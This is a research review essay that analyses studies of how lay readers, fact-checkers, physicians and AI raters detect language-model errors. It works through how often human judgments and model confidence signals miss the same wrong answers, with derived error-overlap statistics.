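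In one question, GPT-3.5 had to pick which of four compounds had the wrong name. The right answer was AlBr₃, listed as "aluminum tribromide" (chemists call it aluminum bromide). GPT-3.5 chose Fe(NO₃)₃ and explained that its correct name is iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate. But the question already listed it as iron(III) nitrate. A careful reader could catch this error without knowing any chemistry, although the tone of the explanation gives no hint of a mistake.

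### How readers did

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Trivia |
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of model confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC of readers, wording matched to model confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader of ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% of the time. The team calculated this figure, the AUC, separately for each person, so readers' general optimism (average ratings of 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for PaLM 2) doesn't explain it. With GPT-4o, which was right more often, readers were almost as well calibrated as the model (an average error of 0.17 against 0.14), but they were no better at telling which answers were wrong.

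People who thought they knew a subject did little better than others. On GPT-3.5's answers, those who rated their own knowledge above 50% had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the team found no evidence of a real difference.

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect may depend on the model. In the first version of the paper, which had fewer participants and two explanation lengths instead of three, length mattered only for the least certain explanations from PaLM 2.

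When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Overriding the model therefore made them less accurate. They still had some ability to spot errors, since the model was right about half the time overall but only 39% of the time when they overrode it.

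These percentages give a rough miss rate. Suppose the model was right in 510 of 1,000 responses. Participants overrode it in 180 cases, and it was wrong in about 110 of those. They therefore accepted about 380 of its 490 wrong answers, or 78%, and about 440 of its 510 right ones, or 86%. The 78% is close to the result of a 2026 study by Wharton researchers, in which people accepted an AI's wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

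### What this says about overlap

Steyvers and colleagues tested readers and the signal on the same answers but don't report how many wrong answers both missed. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, that readers have an AUC of 0.59 and the signal has one of 0.75, and that each threshold is set to accept 80% of right answers. Readers would then miss 70 of every 100 wrong answers, and the signal would miss 46. Under the Fréchet bounds, both would miss between 16 and 46 of the same answers, or 32 if their misses are independent.

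The signal would therefore catch at least 24 of the 70 errors that readers miss, and possibly as many as 54. Readers might catch anywhere from none to 30 of the signal's 46 misses. By the calculation in the previous section, readers this weak can raise the signal's AUC by only about 0.01, even if their ratings are unrelated to the signal.

Narrowing these bounds requires a correlation between readers and the signal across individual wrong answers, which the supplement doesn't report. It reports correlations between participants, but only on averages for nine combinations of tone and length, because two people rarely rated the same question in the same version. These correlations were about 0.55 for the two multiple-choice experiments and 0.34 for trivia. They show that people react to tone and length in similar ways, which would lead them to miss some of the same errors, but not whether the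 signal also misses those errors.

The team has made its data public, so someone else could do the count. The data include about 160 wrong answers from GPT-3.5, each with four or five ratings from people who read the ordinary explanation. That is enough for a useful estimate of the overall overlap, but not to say much about how hard any one error is for readers to spot.

Such a count would need a correction, because spreading the questions evenly across confidence levels makes confident errors look rarer than they are. Models usually give high confidence to most of their answers, so an even spread leaves out many high-confidence answers, including errors that the signal misses. The table shows a made-up model that gives 1,000 answers, first in ordinary use and then in an evenly spread sample of the same size.

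| Model confidence | Error rate | Answers in ordinary use | Errors | Answers in even sample | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10% | 700 | 70 | 250 | 25 |
| Second | 30% | 100 | 30 | 250 | 75 |
| Third | 50% | 100 | 50 | 250 | 125 |
| Lowest | 70% | 100 | 70 | 250 | 175 |
| All | | 1,000 | 220 | 1,000 | 400 |

In ordinary use, 70 of the 220 errors (32%) are in the highest confidence group, compared with 25 of 400 (6%) in the even sample. Judged on the even sample, a check that accepts only answers in this group would seem to miss very few errors, and errors missed by both the check and any reader would seem rarer still. The AUC does not reflect this difference, since it is 0.77 in ordinary use and 0.76 in the even sample.

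The distortion in the real experiment was probably largest for GPT-4o, which was right on 85% of all 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the selected ones. PaLM 2 was right on 51% of all the questions and 50% of the selected ones. To correct for the distortion, an analyst could count joint misses within each confidence band, then weight each band by its share of the full question set.

### Letting readers see the signal

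When the team prompted the models to say they weren't sure, readers' average ratings fell to 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.48 for PaLM 2. This suggested that matching the tone of each explanation to the model's confidence could help readers.

The team simulated matching each answer's wording to the model's confidence. Participants had seen "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" versions regardless of that confidence, so the analysis kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" matched one above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "sure" matched anything higher. With matched wording, readers' AUC rose from around 0.59 to between 0.65 and 0.69.

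The gain is probably a little overstated because the team chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. The average AUC for GPT-3.5 over all the cut-offs the team tried was 0.65, not 0.69. The prompts also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When GPT-3.5 had to sound unsure about its iron nitrate answer, it wrote that iron(III) nitrate is a correct name for the compound, which is why the answer is wrong. On a physics question it had answered correctly, a short "not sure" explanation ended by recommending a wrong option.

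Matched wording makes the two checks less independent, because the reader's rating now partly repeats the token probability. If a model puts a high probability on a wrong answer, its explanation opens with "I am sure", which gives the reader another reason to accept it. Both checks could therefore miss the same errors more often, even as readers' AUC improves. In the extreme case, readers' ratings would be only a noisy copy of the model's confidence, and treating their agreement as a second opinion would count the same evidence twice.

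*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also warns that displayed confidence can give false reassurance, especially on questions unlike those used to test it. Steyvers and colleagues don't report how often readers accepted confident errors when the wording matched the model's confidence, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are long out of date, and GPT-4o is far behind current systems. Newer models make fewer errors on questions like these, but people still seem to have trouble finding the errors that remain. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They had 125 high school graduates each judge eight answers, four right and four wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems from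 an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.66 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.61 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.65 |

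The last column applies the bell-curve model from the previous section to the two acceptance rates. Seeing the chatbot's full reasoning and seeing arguments for and against its answer seem to help people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally, with a stricter threshold among people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really help and that the reasoning merely persuades, but their numbers don't quite support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. With about 100 wrong answers per row, a gap of seven percentage points could also easily be chance.

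Speakers of other languages also trust confident wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that reliance rates differ between languages but are high in every language tested.

Whether readers and token probabilities miss different errors depends partly on how closely a model's words match its probabilities. If the words sound sure while the probabilities are spread out, readers will tend to accept errors that the probabilities flag. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models on eight tasks. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where a model was often wrong and spread its probability over several options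 but still stated high confidence.

One possible reason is that a model's words reflect its commitment to an answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has given an answer, it produces whatever explanation best fits that answer, which makes it sound assertive. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some support. Stated confidence predicted whether a model would decline to answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Confidence also depends on whose answer the model is judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they were the model's own.

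Some recent models do better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. But on the unusual task in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), stated confidence was informative for only one of six frontier models.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer the same and changed the preceding text, which altered the token probabilities enough to change which answers ranked higher. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, this reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the better AUC. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability of the answer letter straight after the question, before any explanation, so they might have found a larger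 or smaller gap between readers and model at another position.

None of these papers compares lay readers with token probabilities on the same answers. For newer models, the claim that readers and probabilities miss different errors is therefore an inference from the weak connection between a model's wording and its token probabilities.

### Errors with no visible mark

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small language model that Apple includes in its devices, which app developers can use without sending data to a server. They wanted to see whether users could tell when the model was wrong. Token probabilities were unavailable because Apple doesn't give developers access to them.

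The model's stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions, even though most of the answers were wrong, and its AUC was 0.47, about the same as guessing. The team also asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist, and the model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them.

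The team tested whether wrong answers look different from right ones, using 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, of which 858 were right and 2,161 wrong. It measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and stated confidence. A classifier trained to predict correctness from all 15 reached an AUC of 0.55, and a more flexible one reached 0.57. The best single feature would have reached about 0.53.

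Pandey and colleagues call this equivalent to chance, meaning that it is reliably below 0.60, the lowest AUC they consider useful, though it is still slightly better than guessing. They also say that Apple's errors are harder to detect than those of three comparable models, but they report an AUC of 0.54 for one of these, Google's Gemma. For the other two, the classifier reached 0.59 and 0.64.

Repeated sampling worked much better. The team asked for five answers to each question and measured how far they agreed, which gave an AUC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics problems. Answer length, which takes no extra work to measure, had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.68.

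The team then built a filter that withholds an answer when the samples disagree too much, and tested it on 103 factual questions. Without the filter, the model gave 44 right answers and 59 confident wrong ones. The filter blocked 54 of the wrong answers, but also 20 of the right ones. The samples largely agreed on the five wrong answers that got through, and such errors can be far more common. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of wrong answers for which every sample had the same meaning ranged from 39% to 99% across data sets.

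No people took part in the audit, so the claim that users can't detect these errors is an inference. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that measuring actual harm would take a user study. People might do worse than the classifier, which learned from thousands of graded answers that no user has. They might also do better, because a knowledgeable reader would mainly check whether the answer fits what they already know, and the 15 features leave that out. The lay readers in the Steyvers experiment had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, though they could read whole explanations.

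The audit doesn't measure overlap either. The 0.55 means that right and wrong answers look alike on average, but the most convincing wrong answers could still be the ones on which all five samples agree. A reader and the filter would then miss the same errors.

### Hedging as a warning sign

Readers lower their ratings when a model says it isn't sure, so hedging could be a useful warning if models hedged mainly when they were wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered two versions of 142 factual questions, one complete and one missing a key piece of information. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then coded the answers for hedges such as "I think" or "might".

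The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Someone who accepted every unhedged answer would therefore miss 75.3% of the errors, with a range from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% compared with 40%), but hedges were too rare to be of much use, and the AUC was only 0.56.

When questions left out information, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they had to guess what the question was about, and 52% of these answers were wrong. They hedged only 27% of those wrong answers, compared with 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

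The instructions to the models and the coding of hedges may both have affected these figures. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, so ordinary chats might contain more of it. The coders agreed only moderately on hedges at first (0.50, where 1 is perfect), and reached full agreement after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

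The study covers only what a reader could see. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the team dropped its plan to test the models by asking the same questions repeatedly. Nobody outside the team judged the answers. It is therefore unknown how many of the unhedged errors would have fooled a reader, and how many of those an automated confidence signal would have caught.

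## Fact-checkers and an AI rater on 1,918 sentences

The lay readers in the last section had only an answer's wording and their own knowledge to go on, but fact-checkers and software can look things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI system check the same 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot Gemini. They wanted to know whether combining the two sets of verdicts would work better than using the better set alone.

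### The sentences, the checker and the raters

The sentences come from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when Google still called the chatbot Bard. In a typical example, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the reply explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algal blooms. The sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

People specially trained in fact-checking produced the reference labels. Three of them rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the label. The team dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought didn't need checking.

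The AI rater is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The final verdict was the one most of these outputs reached, and the confidence was the share that reached it, from 0.5 to 1.

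This is a form of sampling consistency, but the samples come from a separate checker, so it doesn't measure how sure the chatbot was of the sentence it wrote. The number is the checker's confidence in its verdict, whether it accepts or rejects the sentence. If 90% of the outputs reject a sentence, the confidence is 0.9, even though the sentence looks doubtful.

The checker and the writer are both Gemini models, so they may have learned some of the same falsehoods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that different language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Web search should reduce the overlap in errors here, because the checker can find sources that contradict what it learned in training.

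The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. The team selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. The raters did their own research online, and each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average. Besides "accurate" and "inaccurate", they could choose labels such as "unsupported" or "disputed". The team counted those labels, and ties, as inaccurate.

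### Sending doubtful sentences to people

A single rater agreed with the reference labels 75.1% of the time, the majority of raters 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. Jain and colleagues then combined the AI and human verdicts by deferral, keeping the AI's verdict where its confidence was above a threshold and using the human majority everywhere else. With a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 sentences and the combined verdicts agreed with the reference labels 89.3% of the time. A gain this large over the AI alone would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012).

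| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with confidence up to 0.62 | 1,638 with confidence above 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% (derived) |
| Human majority accuracy | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% (derived) |
| AI errors (derived) | 236 | 111 | 125 |
| Human majority errors (derived) | 372 | 80 | 292 |

Jain and colleagues don't state the derived figures, which follow from the published percentages by subtraction. The figures add up correctly, with 125 AI errors above the threshold and 80 human errors below it making 205, or 10.7% of the sentences.

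About 125 of the AI rater's 236 errors therefore lie above the threshold and never reach a person. They make up 61% of the errors that remain after deferral. If human and AI errors above the threshold are unrelated, the human majority would be right on about 103 of the 125. But it would also be wrong on about 270 sentences that the AI gets right, so sending every sentence to people would add more errors than it removed.

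Deferring to people works here because their accuracy falls less than the AI's on sentences where the AI is unsure. The AI drops from 92% to 60%, while people drop from about 82% to 71%, so some of the difficulty is shared. The appendix gives a higher figure of 84.7% for the same majority vote on all sentences. If that figure is correct, people score about 87% rather than 82% where the AI is more confident, and more of the difficulty is shared.

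The team chose the threshold on the same sentences it used to measure the gain, which probably inflates the measured gain a little, and nobody has tested the threshold on new sentences. A later wave of ratings gave 90.3% at the same threshold, so the gain doesn't depend on one set of raters.

Deferral has done less well on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by one of the same researchers, compared lay raters with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions from eight sources, including graduate-level science and long reading passages. The model was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The 0.4-point gain over the model alone is too small to distinguish from chance.

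People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items. This implies that both were wrong on about 22% of items, compared with 16% if their errors were independent, and that their errors had a correlation of about 0.29. Participants could use AI tools for research as long as they didn't rely on them entirely, which may have made their errors more like the model's. Some of the shared errors could still be caught, because on questions with several possible wrong answers, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement shows that there is an error.

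Even so, someone who always knew whom to believe would have gained 8.9 points, while deferral gained 0.4. A threshold on AI confidence selects questions that are hard for the AI, but deferral helps only on questions where people do better, and many hard questions are hard for both. Similarly, in *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) found that when people and AI disagreed in a team quiz game, the model's reported confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

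The task most similar to checking Gemini's sentences was a set of factual questions that require web searches. The AI scored 86.7% on these, people 69.4% and the combination 88.3%. The combination's gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone is the same as in the DeepMind study, but it comes from three questions out of 180.

### How much the totals reveal about overlap

The accuracies in the DeepMind study put only loose limits on how many sentences both judges got wrong. The limits on joint misses from the first section also apply to joint errors. Based on the overall totals alone, the AI and the human majority could share anywhere from 0 to 236 errors. Treating the two confidence groups separately lowers the upper limit only to 205 (80 below the threshold and 125 above it). If errors were independent within each group, the judges would share about 54.

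These limits leave open how much better a combination could do. If there were no joint errors, someone who always knew which judge to believe would never make a mistake. With 205 joint errors, that person would score 89.3%, which the simple threshold already achieves.

The counts also combine misses with false alarms, and only joint misses leave a falsehood undetected. The scoring rules probably increase the share of human errors that are false alarms, because a rater who chose "unsupported" after finding no source for a true sentence counts as having rejected it. There could therefore be far fewer joint misses than joint errors.

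Jain and colleagues measured part of the overlap for the 280 doubtful sentences. In a second wave with new ratings, individual raters working without help were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. (The majority's accuracy on all 280 sentences was also 71.3%, by coincidence.) The average rater therefore shared about 43 of the AI's 111 errors, compared with the 36 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between rater and AI errors works out to 0.10.

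That is a low figure, but the correlation could be higher for a majority vote, because a single rater makes many careless mistakes that have nothing to do with the AI. The figure also comes only from sentences on which the AI's own outputs were divided, 280 in all. The study gives no such breakdown for the 125 confident errors, where a shared false belief would do the most damage.

### How assistance creates shared errors

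The second wave mainly tested whether the AI rater could help the people who took over its doubtful cases. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of its output or none of it. They saw an on-screen warning that the information could be misleading.

| Shown to raters | Accuracy where AI was right | Accuracy where AI was wrong | AI errors an average rater shared, out of 111 | Error correlation |
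|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 43 | 0.10 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 40 | 0.17 |
| The same plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 61 | 0.44 |

The 45% and the last two columns are calculations from the published accuracies.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict often adopted them, right or wrong. They were 69.8% accurate on these sentences, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, though the difference could be due to chance. They made fewer mistakes of their own and more of the AI's, and the correlation between their errors and the AI's rose from 0.10 to about 0.44. Psychologists call this over-reliance, and it makes a human check less useful even when the human's average accuracy goes up.

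Raters who saw only quotations and search results avoided the problem. They were right 73.3% of the time, the only clear improvement over the unassisted group, and did no worse where the AI was wrong. They still had to draw their own conclusions from the evidence. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have found good sources even when its final verdict was wrong. The correlation rises slightly in this row too, but only because raters improved most where the AI was right. They shared no more of its errors than the unassisted group did, so a higher error correlation isn't always a bad sign.

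Other versions fell in between. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. A verdict by itself had no clear effect. Two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor harmed, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it. In a separate test, people could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

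Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Showing the answers did no measurable harm, but it did little to help people catch the model's errors.

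AI assistance can also make different people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a score for how much people's mistakes overlapped fell from 47 to 26 when AI helped them. A likely reason is that good advice removes the errors that most people make on the same hard cases. But the score only compares people with each other, so the remaining errors could still be the AI's.

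### When practice removed the benefit

To see how much the evidence could add to deferral, the DeepMind team collected more ratings from people who saw only search results and quotations. The majority of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences, and combining their ratings with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set. Of the roughly 167 remaining errors, three quarters are confident AI errors that better help for the raters can't reduce, because no person saw those sentences.

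Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may come from practice, since the team let people from all the earlier experiments take part. In a third wave, the average unassisted rater was right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave, which supports this explanation.

| Third wave: what raters saw | Combined accuracy at a threshold of 0.62 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
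| The same plus reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| All of these and a confidence score | 88.9% |

For these practised raters, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and the full output with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Deferral still worked, so the gain from combining separate judgments was more durable than the gain from assistance.

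### Teams that interact and judgments combined afterwards

A much larger body of research finds that people working with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

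The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. Human-AI teams beat people by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell 0.54 standard deviations behind the AI when it was better. One experiment in the review shows both patterns with the same interface. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the team. It also scored 73% at identifying birds, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

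In more than 95% of the systems in this review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The review therefore covers teams that interact, and offers little evidence about combining judgments that people and AI make separately. The DeepMind study includes both arrangements. When people with AI assistance decided every sentence, they did better than unassisted people but no better than the AI alone, which fits the review's findings. The combination did better than the AI alone only when a threshold limited people to the sentences they judged more accurately than the AI did.

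The general pattern also holds for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and shared almost no studies with the earlier review. Teams of people and AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work.

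AI agents carried out the new review, and an agent from another company's model family audited samples of their work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may make similar errors, so agreement between the agents doesn't prove the data are right.

People working with an AI sometimes do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they also did better than they did on their own, even on questions the AI couldn't solve. But in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people checking facts with AI advice were right 66% of the time, and the AI alone was right 70% of the time. Feedback may explain some of the variation. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 review and found clear losses when people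 saw AI explanations but never learned the correct answers, and tentative evidence of gains when they did learn them.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared giving people an AI's advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately. It used ten data sets, including skin cancer, deepfake videos and news headlines. In the separate version, a second person breaks the tie if the first person and the AI disagree. This version was more accurate on all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, but between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person.

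The advantage of separate judgments came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, separate judgments did about 12 points worse than advice. When a first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, sided against it only 47% of the time. The second person often got the same cases wrong as the AI, which is the effect of shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

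When the advice was wrong, people who had judged correctly kept their own answer 80% of the time. But they also resisted correct advice, accepting it only 34% of the time when it contradicted them. The DeepMind raters, by contrast, relied too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Whether seeing an AI's judgment creates shared errors therefore depends on how much weight people give it. Keeping the judgments separate prevents people from copying the AI's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent errors that both would make independently.

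### Errors that fool every labeller

The DeepMind figures treat the majority of three trained labellers as the truth. The team reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but even a few wrong labels matter when joint errors are rare. If 3% of the labels, or about 58, were wrong at random, the AI and the human majority would both be right on roughly 40 of those sentences, and the analysis would count them all as joint errors. Independent errors would produce only about 54 joint errors in total.

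Mistakes that labellers share with the judges have the opposite effect. If the labellers believe a false sentence, its reference label is "accurate". If a person and an AI rater also judge it accurate, both verdicts count as correct and the joint miss is not recorded. An AI rater that detects the falsehood is marked wrong. Some of the 236 AI errors could be correct detections like this.

Adding labellers helps catch errors that individuals miss independently, but not those that fool nearly everyone. If 15 of 300 false sentences fool nearly everyone, and each labeller independently misses 10% of the rest, a majority of three labellers would pass the 15 and about 8 others. A majority of nine would pass the same 15 and probably none of the others. The labels would look more reliable because the labellers would agree more clearly, but the error count would still leave out the most convincing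 errors.

The labellers, the crowd and the AI rater in the DeepMind study may also have used some of the same sources, since the crowd and the AI both searched the web and the labellers probably did too. Under the crowd's instructions, a claim counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, so a falsehood that nobody had corrected in print would count as accurate.

Jain and colleagues expect good reference labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. Once AI verdicts are as good as those of experts, researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which side is wrong. For some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may already be no good way to get such labels. Where possible, researchers can use questions whose answers were fixed before the model responded, such as the exam questions Steyvers and colleagues used. An answer key can also contain mistakes, but the model's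 persuasive wording can't have caused them.

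## Doctors, neuroscientists and models answering the same questions independently

The lay readers and fact-checkers in the last two sections all started from text that a model had written. Other studies ask people and models the same questions separately and measure how often both get the same ones wrong. The model's wording can't sway the person in these studies, so if both are wrong, the cause is a hard question or a gap in what both know.

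Checking a finished answer is a different task from answering independently, and the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller. A person who reads a persuasive wrong answer can abandon a correct opinion and then share the model's error. But rejecting an answer can be easier than finding the right one. A doctor who can't name a patient's disease may still notice that the model's suggestion contradicts a blood test.

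### Physicians and models on 2,133 cases

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals post and solve them. Each case is a vignette, a short written account of a patient's symptoms, history and test results. The data include 2,133 cases and 40,762 responses from 3,669 physicians, most of them still in training. Each case's author supplied the correct diagnosis, and editors vetted it before anyone tried to solve the case.

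The team gave the same vignettes to five models that are now well out of date: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Mistral Large, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Llama 2 70B. Each model had to list the five most probable diagnoses in order. Physicians could give either a ranked list or a single diagnosis.

To combine the lists, software matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so synonyms counted as the same disease. Each diagnosis then scored the weight of whoever proposed it divided by its rank, added up across the lists. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, and a model with a weight of 1.5 lists the clot first and pneumonia third. The clot scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 and pneumonia scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the clot ranks first on the combined list.

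The team learned the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each case a group member got right, its weight went up by the share of the group that got the case wrong, so a correct answer counted more when more of the others were wrong. The team gave all physicians the same weight because many had solved only a few cases.

A single physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, the models in 46% to 66%, and groups of five physicians in 78%. Groups combining physicians and models did best. Adding one physician improved every model, including those more accurate than the average physician, and the weakest model gained the most. When the strongest model was paired with a single physician, at least one of them listed the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would do slightly worse than five physicians.

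The published percentages also show how often both sides failed on the same case.

| Correct diagnosis not on the list | Strongest model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 34% | 54% |
| One physician | 49% | 49% |
| Both (derived) | 24% | 34% |
| Both, if errors were independent | 17% | 26% |
| Error correlation (derived) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Five physicians together | 22% | 22% |
| Both model and five physicians (derived) | 15% | 19% |
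| Both, if errors were independent | 7% | 12% |
| Error correlation (derived) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Physicians listed the correct diagnosis 30% of the time when the strongest model left it out, and 38% of the time when the weakest model did. When a physician left it out, the strongest model listed it 51% of the time and the weakest 31%. As Zöller and colleagues argue, these numbers show that people and models complement each other. But physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, so they did much worse than usual on the cases where a model failed. The resulting error correlation of 0.3 is about the same as the one between lay raters and GPT-5-mini in the previous section.

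The correlation with the strongest model is a little higher for five physicians than for one. This fits the suspicion that a majority vote in the DeepMind study would have had a higher correlation than the low 0.10 found for single raters.

Some of the physicians' failures may come from short lists, since those who stopped after one diagnosis had fewer chances to include the correct one than a model that gave five. The editors also chose cases for their teaching value, which probably left out many routine cases and some very hard ones. Ordinary practice has a wider range of difficulty, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument the correlation would tend to be higher there.

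### Different errors or just more opinions

Pooling almost any set of opinions cancels some random mistakes, so a gain from mixed groups doesn't prove that people and models make different mistakes. Zöller and colleagues kept the number of opinions constant by replacing one physician in a group with a model. The group improved if the model was one of the two best. This doesn't prove it either, because those two models were also more accurate than the average physician.

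Combining the models gives more convincing evidence that physicians make different errors. When only the first diagnosis on the list counted, adding the other four models to the best one barely improved its results, though at least three of the four were better than the average physician. Adding a single physician did improve them. This is hard to explain unless physicians' errors differ more from the best model's than the other models' errors do. When all five diagnoses on the list counted, combining the models did help, so their errors weren't identical.

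When two models were both wrong, they also put the same wrong disease first more often than a physician and a model did when both were wrong. The vocabulary contains over 83,000 disorders, so unrelated errors are spread across many diagnoses, while votes for the correct diagnosis add up.

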